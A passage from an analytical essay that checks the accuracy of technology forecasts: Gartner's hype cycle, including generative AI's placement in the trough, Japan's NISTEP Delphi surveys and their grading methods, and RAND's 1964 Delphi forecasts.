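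The guide's examples are now old enough to check. Web services and biometrics had just entered the trough, and both recovered. Micro fuel cells were at the trigger stage and never became an ordinary consumer product. The guide classed video on demand as a ghost, along with interactive television and internet terminals. Netflix began streaming four years after the guide, and video on demand is now a normal way to watch television. This isn't strictly a miss, because Linden and Fenn allowed for ghosts that re-emerge, but a company that stayed out of the business because of the label would have made an expensive mistake.

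### Twenty-two years instead of eight

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own data. They followed 46 energy and utility technologies through the charts of 2003 to 2009 and found that these moved forward by an average of 0.23 stages a year. The implied time for the whole path is simple to work out:

- Five stages at 0.23 a year take 5 ÷ 0.23 = 21.7 years, or about 22.
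- Gartner's normal technologies cover five stages in five to eight years, which is 0.63 to 1 stage a year. That is roughly three to four times as fast.

The first figure is slightly unfair to Gartner, because Linden and Fenn say the hype cycle ends at the start of the plateau. Reaching that point takes four stages, or 4 ÷ 0.23 = 17.4 years, which is still more than twice the upper end of the normal range.

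The seven editions span six years, in which the average technology advanced about 1.4 stages. A normal technology would have advanced between 3.8 and 6 stages, so if many of the technologies had been normal, the editions would have shown them covering most of the path.

Most of the 46 left the charts before reaching the last stage. Four first appeared in that stage, when they were already mainstream, so readers of the earlier charts had no warning of them. For planning purposes, the charts missed these four, regardless of their later positions.

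These numbers come from the energy industry, which limits what they can show about technology in general. Power companies replace equipment slowly and under heavy regulation, and Linden and Fenn list regulation and the need for new infrastructure among the signs of a long-fuse technology. Seventeen to 22 years is about what they would expect for that group. The calculation also assumes that technologies move at the same pace through every stage, which six years of data can't establish. The study shows that the five-to-eight-year figure is badly wrong for energy, but it is less clear how wrong it is for software.

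Mark Raskino, a Gartner analyst, also gave a longer figure, telling The Irish Times that hype cycles can last 10 to 30 years. His example was customer relationship management (software and methods for keeping track of customers), which took about 20 years to become a norm in business. This agrees much better with Dedehayir and Steinert than with the 2003 guide. Raskino's range is probably more realistic, but it is of little use to a company deciding on next year's budget.

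Dedehayir and Steinert also re-examined 23 hype patterns from earlier publications. They suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries and add them to older models of a technology's life, such as the S-shaped curve of adoption, without necessarily keeping Gartner's cycle. That seems right to me. Enthusiasm often runs ahead of products, but that doesn't mean every product has the same future.

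### How many technologies complete the path

In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany looked for a review of Gartner's old hype cycle charts, found none, and wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well".

Mullany counted more than 200 technologies on the emerging-technology charts. Only a handful, including cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink, had appeared early and then moved through the stages roughly as the model predicts. More than 50 appeared in only one edition. He also found that Gartner had failed to identify most of the period's important technologies early.

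The technologies on the 1995 chart had mixed outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became commonplace. Emergent computing disappeared from public view. Speech recognition looked nearly finished but took decades longer.

In August 2024 *The Economist* extended Mullany's work in an article called *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and disappointment to widespread use. Many others become widely used without a slump. Of the technologies that fall into the trough, it estimated that six in ten never recover.

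Together, the two estimates imply that roughly 50 of every 100 technologies fall into the trough. About 20 of those, or four in ten, climb out and complete the path, while the other 30 stay there. The 50 that never enter the trough either succeed without one or never attract enough excitement to disappoint anyone. These figures assume that both estimates cover the same technologies and that every recovery counts as a completed path.

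Mullany's four out of more than 200 is about 2%, a tenth of *The Economist*'s share. Their different criteria probably explain much of the gap. Mullany checked whether Gartner had caught a technology early and whether its dots then moved along the curve in order, so a gap in Gartner's coverage counts against the model. *The Economist* estimated how often technologies rise, slump and recover, whether or not Gartner showed them doing so. Both figures depend on judgements about what counts as a slump or as widespread use, and neither Mullany nor *The Economist* tested a threshold that Gartner had set in advance. Still, it is hard to interpret either figure as showing that technologies usually complete the cycle.

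Gartner's best-known advice is that companies should neither buy a technology because it is fashionable nor ignore it because it has disappointed people. These figures support the warning against buying at the peak. But a company that keeps investing in a technology in the trough, because the curve turns upwards afterwards, is backing something with about a 40% chance of recovery.

### Technologies that vanish between editions

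A technology may disappear from the charts because it failed, or because Gartner renamed it, split it in two or moved it to one of its specialised charts.

The emerging-technology chart also loses technologies because Gartner selects them partly by current interest. Gartner's Betsy Burton said that it features technologies with "particularly high levels of interest" and those with the potential for significant impact (Compare the Cloud's *Gartner's 2015 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech*). Selecting by interest brings technologies onto the chart when they get publicity and removes them when it fades. Publicity fades by definition in the trough, so the chart is most likely to drop technologies just when readers need to know whether they will recover.

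A fair assessment of Gartner would therefore trace what became of each technology that disappeared from the hype cycles, since counting them all as failures would be too harsh and ignoring them would be too generous. This would be slow work because there are more than 200 of them.

Some technologies also enter the charts late. Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared on one in 2006, already past the peak and on the slope of enlightenment.

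*Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen, 2020) analysed 151 technologies from the charts of 2008 to 2017. It gave each one a rank based on Gartner's own placements and calculated six kinds of index from the results, so it does not settle how well the charts predicted what happened. Augmented reality came first, followed by human augmentation, quantum computing and speech recognition. Autonomous vehicles were sixth and idea management tenth.

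The "winners" here are technologies that score well on Gartner's own charts. The researchers did not compare them with later sales or use, so their ranking summarises Gartner's opinions without testing them. The ranking also doesn't look especially good as a forecast. Speech recognition is now standard on phones, but quantum computers are still mostly research machines, and the Horizon panels kept pushing back their forecasts for augmented reality.

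### The dates

Researchers have mostly checked whether technologies follow the path on Gartner's charts. They have less often checked its estimates of how many years a technology will take to reach the plateau, although readers could act on those estimates most easily.

Gartner changed its forecast for autonomous vehicles within a year. In 2015 it put them five to ten years from the mainstream, or between 2020 and 2025. In 2016, according to Analytics India Magazine, it changed the estimate to more than ten years, or after 2026. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in a number of cities, but far fewer than 30% of motorists use autonomous vehicles, so the 2015 forecast was premature and the revision was right.

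The revision was also much easier to get right, because "more than ten years" has no upper limit and only an early arrival can prove it wrong. Counting it as equal to a forecast of two to five years would reward analysts for putting everything difficult in the last band.

Analytics India Magazine was much more favorable, calling Gartner's accuracy in classifying technologies and predicting their timing remarkable. It gave the tablet computer on the 2005 chart as an example. But one example doesn't show how often Gartner was right, and the same article reported the change of mind about autonomous vehicles.

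To its credit, Gartner uses its "obsolete before plateau" symbol to acknowledge that some technologies will never complete the path. The prediction can be checked, since it is wrong if a marked technology later becomes mainstream. The symbol also gives the analysts a way to predict failures correctly, which the Horizon panels never had. It does not cover every failure, though, because a technology can stay in the trough for decades without anything replacing it.

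Linden and Fenn called the chart useful for teaching people about the pattern of excitement and disappointment, and recommended other methods, such as scorecards that rate technologies against each other, for deciding what to invest in. The chart's errors about timing would matter less if Gartner's readers used it only to learn about that pattern. But the firm prints a time band beside every technology, and it now says that the charts help companies avoid adopting something too early or too late.

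Forecasts may also change what they describe. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine) contrasts consultancies, which use hype models to guide investment, with academic research on the "performative force" of expectations, meaning their power to influence what people do. Placing a technology near the peak of the hype cycle might attract money that helps it succeed, or so many weak vendors that the slump is deeper.

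### Generative AI in the trough

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code, has moved along the curve quickly. The table shows what Gartner placed and where.

| Chart or statement | What Gartner placed | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging technologies, 2023 | Generative AI | At the peak |
| Emerging technologies, 2024 | Generative AI | Just past the peak |
| 2025 edition | Generative AI | Sliding into the trough |
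| Spending forecast, January 2026 | AI | In the trough throughout 2026 |
| Generative AI, 2026 | Coding assistants, image and video generation, summarising | Climbing the slope |

The 2023 position comes from APMdigest, the 2024 one from Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* and its announcement, and the 2025 one from the Financial Times' *Generative AI's rapid journey through the 'hype cycle'*. The last row is from Digital Today, which also reported that none of the 30 technologies on that chart had reached the plateau.

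Gartner's 2023 dot, at the peak, stood for generative AI as a whole. Its 2026 dots, on the slope, stand for particular uses of generative AI, while a Gartner analyst was still placing AI in general in the trough. Comparing the 2023 dot with the 2026 dots gives two stages in three years, or 0.67 stages a year, which is nearly three times the speed of the energy technologies and within Gartner's normal range. A grader who used the analyst's placement instead could reach a different verdict on the same forecast.

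Generative AI improved sharply and gained users in 2025, the year it entered the trough, though readers may take "trough" to mean that a technology has stopped improving or that people have stopped using it. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Weekly use of ChatGPT, the most popular generative AI product, doubled from 400 million people in February to 800 million in October, according to OpenAI.

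Spending has grown too. The January announcement that put AI in the trough also forecast that the world would spend $2.52 trillion on AI in 2026, up 44% from the year before (Gartner (2026)). By September, Gartner had raised its forecast to $2.7 trillion, which would be growth of 49.5% (Kitson (2026), in *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*). Spending is an imperfect measure of use because it includes data centres that suppliers are building for customers they hope to attract. In the January forecast, AI infrastructure added $401 billion, about half of the year's increase.

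Companies' confidence that they would get their money's worth had fallen. John-David Lovelock, the Gartner analyst behind the January forecast, expected companies to get AI mostly from their existing software suppliers during the trough, and less often through ambitious new projects. By October, Gartner (2026) reported that concerns about generative AI had moved from what the models could do to whether applications were reliable and paid for themselves. This finding about buyers would be useful to someone selling AI to companies.

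Figures for business use are lower than for consumer use. Gartner reported in October that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and that more than 60% expected to within two years. A separate Gartner survey found that 22% had scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach. The 17% and 22% shares are well above the 5% that the 2003 guide associates with the trough and below the 30% at which the plateau begins, so on adoption alone they belong on the slope. However, an organisation may count as having deployed agents when only a few of its staff use them.

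In 2023 Gartner expected generative AI to reach "transformational benefit" within two to five years, or between 2025 and 2028, and that period has not yet ended. In *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), Gartner said that virtual assistants and applications with built-in generative AI would reach the plateau soon. That would be within the forecast period if "soon" means within two years. Reaching the plateau might not make the benefit transformational, and Gartner's announcement set no test for that.

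Gartner's forecasts about projects are easier to check because each has a number and a deadline. It expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, and at least half of generative AI projects to overrun their budgets through 2028. A grader would still need to know which projects Gartner counts and whether it treats a project merged into another as cancelled.

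## Japan's national Delphi surveys since 1971

Japan's government has had experts grade its old forecasts since the early 1990s. They found that about 70% of the forecasts came true at least in part, though most of these came only partly true.

Japan's government has run twelve Delphi surveys since 1971, about one every five years, and each looks about 30 years ahead. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, calls Japan the only country with an uninterrupted series of such surveys. She worked at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the government institute that has run the surveys since the fifth, in 1992.

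### How NISTEP makes and grades the forecasts

NISTEP calls each forecast a topic, meaning a short description of something that might happen. One example is the development of an HIV vaccine, which experts in 1992 expected in 2003.

Panels of specialists write the topics. For the 2010 survey, 135 people in 12 panels wrote 832 topics, according to NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010). A much larger group of experts then rates each topic's importance and estimates when it will be realized, using a two-round Delphi questionnaire. In the 1992 survey, 2,385 people completed both rounds, according to NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*. The median of the second-round answers becomes the forecast date.

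The 1971 survey had 644 topics. The number rose to 1,149 in 1992 and had fallen to 702 by 2019.

In 1992 NISTEP also published grades for the 1971 topics, and each survey up to 2010 brought one more old survey into the grading. The last full round took place in 2009, when the panels preparing the ninth survey graded the first five. They marked every topic as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) defines partial realisation, and a topic qualifies in any of three cases:

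- It had several parts, and at least one had happened but not all.
- It used a word without a measurable meaning, such as an adjective describing performance, so people could argue about whether it had happened.
- Some of what it required had happened.

A vague forecast can therefore earn partial credit simply because it is vague.

### What the 70% contains

In its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research foundation, assessed the state of each survey's topics about 20 years later. The last two columns of the table are simple calculations from its figures.

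| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised | At least partially | Half credit for partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% | 46% |
| 1977 | 21% | 42% | 37% | 63% | 42% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% | 46% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% | 44% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% | 39% |

For 1977, the Institute's chart shows 21% of topics fully realised, 63% partially realised and 16% not realised. This is almost certainly an error, because in NISTEP's 1997 report 63% is the total for full and partial realisation, and 37% of topics were not realised. The table uses NISTEP's figures.

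The share of topics that were fully or partly realised stayed between 63% and 71%, while the share fully realised fell from 28% to 10%. Saying that 70% of the forecasts came true would probably mislead readers, because only about one in seven of the topics counted as successes from the 1992 survey had fully happened.

A score of 100% was never possible, though. Yokoo points out that the panels sometimes listed competing technologies, so the success of one could rule out another.

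NISTEP's choice of which topics to grade may also have raised the early scores. In 1996 its panels graded every topic from the first two surveys that was due by then, but graded topics due later only if they had already come true. This excluded 56 of the 644 topics from 1971 and 107 of the 656 from 1977. If those topics count as failures, the success rates fall from 64% to 58% and from 63% to 53%.

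That correction is too harsh, because the missing topics were not yet due. Counting only topics due by 1995 is fairer and gives 64% and 63%, the same as the published totals. But the rule had a large effect in some fields. Space had the highest score in the 1977 survey, with 17 of 18 graded topics (94%) at least partly realised. The other 14 of the survey's 32 space topics were due later and hadn't happened.

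### Why fewer topics came fully true

The Institute attributes this to the later surveys having more topics about widespread use. One working example is enough to confirm that a technology has been developed, but widespread use depends on prices, laws and habits, and the panels rarely set a threshold for "widespread". Graders tend to mark such topics "partially realised".

This accounts for only part of the fall. Topics about widespread use made up 19% of the list in 1971, 25% in 1977 and 31% in 1982. Their share was lower in the next two surveys, at 26% and 27%, yet the proportion of topics fully realised kept falling, from 20% for the 1982 list to 10% for the 1992 list.

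The drop in short-term topics probably matters more. The Institute also sorted topics by how soon the experts expected them, and short-term topics made up 24% of the list in 1971, 32% in 1977 and 27% in 1982, but 13% in 1987 and under 2% in 1992. Many of the 1971 topics were long overdue when graders looked at them after 20 years, so there had been time to complete them. About 80% of the 1992 topics had forecast dates between 2001 and 2010, and the panels graded them at the end of 2009. A technology that is only just due is likely to be incomplete, even if the forecast was good.

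The grading panels also changed from one survey to the next, and some may have been stricter than others. The 2009 panels sometimes graded similar topics inconsistently. They gave partial credit to a 1982 forecast that traffic control systems would be widely used in cities of more than half a million people, but none to a less demanding 1971 forecast that covered only cities of more than a million.

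Because a topic counts as partially realised as soon as some of it has happened, the total did not fall. Yokoo found that the share of fully realised topics rises over time, while about 30% of topics stay unrealised. She concluded that these topics were either impossible to realise within a few decades or had become obsolete.

Some of the failed forecasts came true later. Experts in the 1992 survey expected a mass storage device that writes more than a gigabyte per second by 2004. In 2009, graders marked this forecast as unrealised because of technical difficulty, but ordinary solid-state drives now write faster than that.

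### The 2022 re-assessment

NISTEP commissioned the Institute for Future Engineering to grade more recent topics, and the Institute reported the results in *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022). It covered 1,596 topics:

- 1,065 from the 2001 survey, many of them repeated or updated from 1997
- 384 that appeared only in the 1997 survey
- 147 from the 1992 survey that earlier graders had marked as unrealised and later surveys had not taken up

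About 70% of the topics had come at least partly true. This matches the earlier figure, but the Institute used a different method. Its staff first looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles. They then sent an online questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts, mainly about topics the staff had marked as unrealised, unknown or "other". Finally, people with experience of earlier surveys decided the unresolved cases and checked the rest.

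Written evidence is an improvement because people outside the panel can check it. But the questionnaire was used to recheck failed topics more often than successful ones, so it was more likely to raise the score than lower it.

The set of topics also differed. In the older figures, a topic repeated in three surveys counts three times. The Institute counted it once, using the latest version, which often set a higher target. It also included the 147 old failures without the old successes from the same survey, which should have lowered the rate. These choices affect the rate in different directions, so it is partly a coincidence that the result was again about 70%. The Institute's summary has no separate figure for full realisation, the part of the score that had been falling.

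### What can be learned about timing

These percentages are scores under the "ever realised" rule, so they do not measure whether the forecast dates were right. Yokoo explains that the 2009 panels did not compare forecast years with actual years, because it is often hard to say exactly when something was realised.

The 1996 grades still allow a rough check, because NISTEP also published them by forecast date. The table combines some of NISTEP's date ranges.

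| Forecast date | 1971 survey, fully | 1971 survey, at least partially | 1977 survey, fully | 1977 survey, at least partially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1985 | 38% | 77% | 40% | 87% |
| 1986 to 1990 | 20% | 59% | 28% | 71% |
| 1991 to 1995 | 9% | 35% | 16% | 54% |
| 1996 to 2000 | 9% | 26% | 7% | 30% |
| 2001 or later | 3% | 22% | 2% | 18% |

If the median dates had been about right, roughly half of the topics due between 1991 and 1995 should have happened by 1996. Counting partial realisation, 54% of these topics in the 1977 survey had happened, which is close to half, but only 35% of those in the 1971 survey had, so its dates were too early. Counting only full realisation, the dates in both surveys were far too early. Even among topics due by 1985, only about 40% had been fully realised by 1996, at least 11 years after their due dates.

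In 1971, a person with no expertise could have guessed that none of the topics due between 1991 and 1995 would be achieved on time. That guess would have been right for at least 65% of them, even with partial successes counted as errors.

The experts were much better at predicting the order of developments than the years. In both surveys, the earlier the forecast date, the more likely the development was to have happened. A government could have used the list to decide which technologies to prepare for first, as long as it didn't rely on the years.

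NISTEP's 1997 report also provides evidence on timing by comparing 382 forecasts that appeared in the same form in 1992 and 1997. The average forecast date moved from late 2006 to early 2013, a delay of 6.3 years over a five-year period. The date moved at least three years later for 342 topics and at least three years earlier for only two. Information technology had the smallest average delay, at 3.9 years, and production technology had the largest, at 8.8. One of the largest single delays was for a method of predicting major earthquakes several days ahead. Its forecast date moved from 2010 to 2023, and both dates have passed without such a method.

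These 382 topics show that postponement was common, but the figure for all topics would probably be lower. Topics that had advanced between the surveys mostly moved to a separate group with a higher target, so those that stayed the same were more likely to have stalled.

### Cancer, solar cells and early surprises

Some topics kept moving for decades. The table follows two of them, using the dates Yokoo collected.

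| Survey | Preventing cancer metastasis | City traffic control system |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Not listed | 1983 |
| 1977 | 1993 | 1996 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 1997 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 1998 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 2003 |
| 2010 | 2023 | Split into several topics |

Metastasis is the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body. Between 1977 and 2010, the forecast date for preventing it moved 30 years later, and it was between 13 and 21 years away in every survey. Three surveys have two dates because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science, and the two groups of experts disagreed by three or four years.

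The delay may be longer than 30 years. The 1977 topic was about practical use, but 2023 is when the 2010 experts expected the technique to be established. They expected general clinical use, the closer equivalent of practical use, in 2032, which would make the delay 39 years.

The 2010 survey asked experts separately when a technology would first work somewhere in the world and when people in Japan would be able to use it. This removes much of the confusion about widespread use and gives later graders two clearer questions.

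The content of the traffic topic also changed. Until 2001 it was mainly about measuring and controlling the flow of cars. In 2005 it was about managing demand for travel, and the 2010 panels split it into topics such as coordinating traffic signals with car engines. A topic can keep reappearing because nobody has been able to achieve it, or because people expect more of it each time.

Some of the solar cell forecasts failed because they were too specific. The 1971 experts expected materials that turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1984, and graders marked this as realised. Experts in the 1987 and 1992 surveys expected large cells with the same efficiency made of amorphous silicon, a cheap, non-crystalline form, in 1998 and 2004 respectively. Graders marked both forecasts as unrealised. Solar panels sold today commonly exceed 20%, but they are made of crystalline silicon. The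 2010 survey no longer named a material, but it still specified thin films, with a forecast date of 2019.

In life science, many topics seemed to arrive early. The 1992 survey had 46 life-science topics with forecast dates after 2010, and by the end of 2009 graders had marked 29 of them (63%) as at least partly realised. In energy and space, only one or two topics arrived ahead of schedule. Yokoo suggests that life-science experts got used to assuming that everything takes a long time. She adds that Delphi surveys are poor at predicting sudden advances.

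The evidence for early arrival is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on partial successes. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that came true more than five years early, nine of them in life science or health, but graders had marked all 13 as only partially realised. One was understanding the mechanism of ageing and using it in anti-ageing therapy. Another was balancing the earth's heat budget, partly by using natural energy and producing less heat. It is hard to see what the graders thought had been achieved on the heat budget by 2009.

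Topics about understanding something are especially easy to rate as partly realised, since research nearly always explains some of it. The rating can also depend on how literally a topic's wording is read. The 1992 experts expected scientists to have sequenced all the DNA bases in human chromosomes by 2010. That forecast was seven years too late if the sequence counts as complete in 2003, when the Human Genome Project announced that it had finished. But about 8% of the sequence was still missing then, and researchers filled in most of it only in 2022, 12 years after the forecast date.

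### Cloning and the median

In the best-known miss, experts in the 1997 survey expected someone to clone livestock from a somatic cell (an ordinary body cell) in 2015. Researchers announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, in February 1997, just after the questionnaire. She had been born the previous July, so the experts were probably forecasting something that had already happened.

The 1971 experts, forecasting 26 years before Dolly, had come much closer than those forecasting a few months before. They expected researchers to be able to reproduce laboratory animals from cultured body cells by 2000, and scientists announced the first mice cloned from body cells in 1998. Experts in 1997 may have known more about why cloning was difficult, and the difficulties were real, but one research group had already overcome them.

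Yokoo uses the case to show a weakness of the Delphi method. The forecast date is a median, so it doesn't show whether a minority expect a breakthrough soon. The second round makes this worse by drawing answers towards the majority. Publishing the quartiles helps, but the range between them still leaves out the earliest quarter of answers, where a well-informed minority would be.

Minority opinions in these surveys were informative. Experts could answer that a topic would never happen, and in the 1971 survey at least 30% of them gave that answer for 72 topics. Only 19% of those topics had come at least partly true by 1996, compared with 58% of all the 1971 topics. For the 20 such topics in the 1977 survey, the figure was 10%. The median dates for these topics did not show this doubt.

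The median forecast can also depend on which specialists answer. In the 1997 survey, marine scientists expected a method of extracting heat from hot underground rock to come into widespread use in 2011. Resource experts expected much the same technology to come into practical use in 2021, even though practical use should come before widespread use.

### Why topics failed

When the 2009 panels marked a topic as unrealised, they also chose a reason from a short list. Technical difficulty was by far the most common reason.

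| Reason | Where it was common | Example and forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | All fields, and over 75% of failures in health | HIV vaccine, 2003 |
| Cost | Energy, transport, construction, space, the oceans | Mining of deep-sea minerals, 2006 |
| Another technology took over | Communications and electronics | Car navigation using a fibre-optic gyrocompass, 2004 |
| Social problems | The 1971 and 1977 surveys | Disposal of high-level nuclear waste, 2009 |
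| Too little demand | The 1971 and 1977 surveys | Programming computers by voice, 1996 |

The share of failures with technical causes grew with each survey, partly because the early surveys had more topics about society, which could fail for social reasons. The graders were also mostly specialists in the technologies, so they may have noticed technical obstacles more readily than a lack of customers.

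Some forecasts failed because the experts chose the wrong technology, even though they had a good idea of what people would want to do with it. The 1992 experts expected a worldwide network of ISDN (a digital telephone system) by 2004. Other technology replaced ISDN, and by 2004 the internet connected most countries. Yokoo notes that every survey had included services such as online shopping, booking and information exchange, though none used the word "internet". The 1971 experts, for example, forecast a global reservation system for travel and hotels by 1980.

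Energy forecasts did badly for a different reason. Only 25% of the graded energy topics from 1971 and 24% of those from 1977 had come at least partly true by 1996. The 1977 survey followed the oil crisis, so it had many topics about replacing oil. Oil prices later settled down, and alternatives such as liquefied coal were then too expensive. The experts had assumed that the crisis would last, but they had not necessarily misjudged the technology.

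Topics that experts rated as important came true more often, but the link is weak. NISTEP turns the ratings into an index from 0 to 100. By 1996, 78% of the 1971 topics with an index above 90 had come at least partly true, compared with 32% of those below 40. There was hardly any pattern between 50 and 90. Across the first five surveys, the average index was 65.5 for fully realised topics, 67.2 for partly realised ones and 61.6 for failures.

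A high rating may help a topic come true by attracting money, and an easy topic may seem more important because people can imagine using it. The Institute for Future Engineering argues that the few fully realised topics from 1992 were of higher quality than those from 1971, because experts had rated them as important. Its averages don't support this, since the importance index was 65.3 for the realised 1992 topics and 66.7 for the realised 1971 ones.

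### The latest survey and the AI topics

NISTEP published the final report of the twelfth survey on 6 March 2026. The Delphi survey is now one of four parts, alongside a horizon scan, scenarios, and workshops on the futures that young people and other citizens want. The Delphi questionnaire covered about 836 topics and looked ahead to 2055 (NISTEP's invitation to take part, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い*, 2024). More than 4,700 experts answered it, according to the science journalist Koiwai (2026) in *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*.

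The experts' priorities had changed a lot in five years. They rated recycling materials in battery manufacturing highest, and three of the next four topics concerned floods or extreme weather. Only one of the top five, protecting control systems and connected devices from intruders, had been in the top ten in 2021.

Ratings had changed quickly before. On a scale from 0 to 2, a lightweight sensor for detecting infections scored 1.00 when NISTEP asked about it in 2019 and 1.44 when it asked again in 2021, after the pandemic had begun. The increase was a reasonable response to events, but it means that a rating partly reflects recent problems.

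AI has had an even more uneven history in the surveys. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) found 122 topics in NISTEP's database that mention AI (*生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*).

| Survey | Topics mentioning AI |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 13 |
| 1992 | 14 |
| 1997 | 10 |
| 2001 | 5 |
| 2005 | 1 |
| 2010 | 0 |
| 2015 | 6 |
| 2019 | 29 |
| 2025 | 44 |

Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the two high points to the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010. Panels write their topics a few years before the results come out, so the surveys lag behind the booms. The panels' choice of topics clearly followed fashion. None of the 2010 survey's 832 topics mentioned AI, although one panel alone had 76 topics on information technology. Two years later, neural networks beat every other method at recognising objects in photographs, which set off the current boom.

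A keyword search can't prove that the 2010 panels missed AI entirely, because a topic can describe something AI does without using the term. Experts in the 1992 survey, for example, forecast a telephone that would interpret between English and Japanese in real time by 2008. The mobile operator NTT Docomo launched such a service in 2012, although its translations were rough. The 1997 survey set a higher standard, the quality of a human simultaneous interpreter, and its forecast of 2012 was much too early.

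Kishimoto and Tomizawa count the AI topics and list their importance ratings, but do not assess whether the forecasts came true. The existing grades for such topics are generous. In 1977, experts forecast technology for translating English documents by 1999. Graders marked this as at least partly realised in 1996, when machine translation was still poor. Experts in the 1992 survey forecast that AI that mimics the way the brain thinks would arrive in 2017. Graders marked this as partly realised in 2009, before the systems that people now call AI existed.

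The forecast for automatic summaries is harder to grade. The 1992 experts expected equipment that could summarise books and documents to any chosen length by 2010, and the 1997 experts expected it by 2009. In 1997, Microsoft Word could already pick out key sentences and shorten a document to a chosen percentage of its length, but the results were often useless. Good summaries of almost any document became widely available with ChatGPT in late 2022. A grader could call the 2009 date 12 years too late or 13 years too early, because the topic specified the length of the summaries but not their quality.

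The AI topics in the 2025 survey are more ambitious. They include general-purpose AI that outperforms experts, AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment, and the use of AI to halve working hours. NISTEP collected the answers in the summer of 2024 and published them in May 2025 in *科学技術等の中長期的な将来予測に関するアンケート調査 (デルファイ調査)* (2025). That delay hardly matters in a 30-year forecast for batteries or flood defences, but some of the experts' answers about AI were probably out of date by the time they appeared.

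## The RAND forecasts of 1964 and the British survey of 1994

Japan's graders seldom compared the year forecast for an event with the year it happened. The RAND study of 1964 is far smaller than any of Japan's surveys, but it allows that comparison because most of its forecasts are median years, many of which have passed.

### The people who answered

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Of the 82, 42 worked for RAND as staff or consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor, who had invented holography. The list of professions includes engineers, physical scientists, mathematicians and economists but no biologists or doctors, although about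 a third of the science panel's 31 final forecasts concerned medicine or biology.

Each questionnaire drew 14 or 15 answers on average, not always from the same people. Depending on the panel, 36% to 53% of participants answered only one of the four rounds. When the organisers repeated a question, the gap between the quartiles of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. Some of that change must come from people joining and leaving the panels.

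### Ten forecasts and what happened

The study's charts list developments in order of median date. For the Moon landing and machine translation, the table gives a range worked out from the neighbouring items on those charts. For the other entries, it gives the median, with the quartiles in brackets.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Astronauts land on the Moon and return | 1968 to 1970 | July 1969 |
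| Global satellite communications | 1968 (1967–1970) | 1969, when Intelsat's satellites covered all three oceans |
| Birth control by pill or other simple, cheap means | 1970 (1970–1983) | The pill had been on sale in the US since 1960 |
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 (1970–1977) | Still incomplete; a Malaysian airliner vanished in 2014 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 | About 2016, for common languages |
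| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No power station yet |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | 2023, on verbal questions |
| Regional weather control at acceptable cost | 1990 (1987–2000) | Not yet |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Not yet |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | 2000, when French doctors reported treating infants with an immune disorder |

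Six of the ten forecast developments have happened, so the panels score 60% under the "ever realised" rule. Three of them, the Moon landing, the pill and gene correction, happened by the forecast date. The Moon landing, gene correction and satellite communications happened within three years either side of the forecast date, so that rule also gives three. It excludes the pill, which came ten years early.

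Even if each date had exactly even odds of being met, a panel would get three or fewer of the ten on time about one time in six. The size of the misses is much stronger evidence against the panel, because the other six forecasts were all more than 30 years too early. Five of these six have published quartiles, and in each case the development had still not arrived by the upper-quartile date, by which three-quarters of the experts had expected it.

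A different ten forecasts would give a different score. The panels expected new materials for ultra-light construction by 1971, and carbon fibre was on the market by then. They also expected passenger or cargo transport by ballistic rocket by 2000 and apes or dolphins bred for low-grade labour by 2020, neither of which happened. Other forecasts are nearly impossible to grade. "Reliable weather forecasts", with a median date of 1975, has no threshold for reliability, and weather forecasts have improved steadily since. The science panel expected wide and socially accepted use of drugs that change personality by 1983. Millions of people were taking tranquillisers such as Valium by then, but graders could disagree about whether those drugs changed their personalities.

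### Machine intelligence

The IQ forecast began as a question about when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The later quartile of the answers was "never". In the next round, Gordon and Helmer asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

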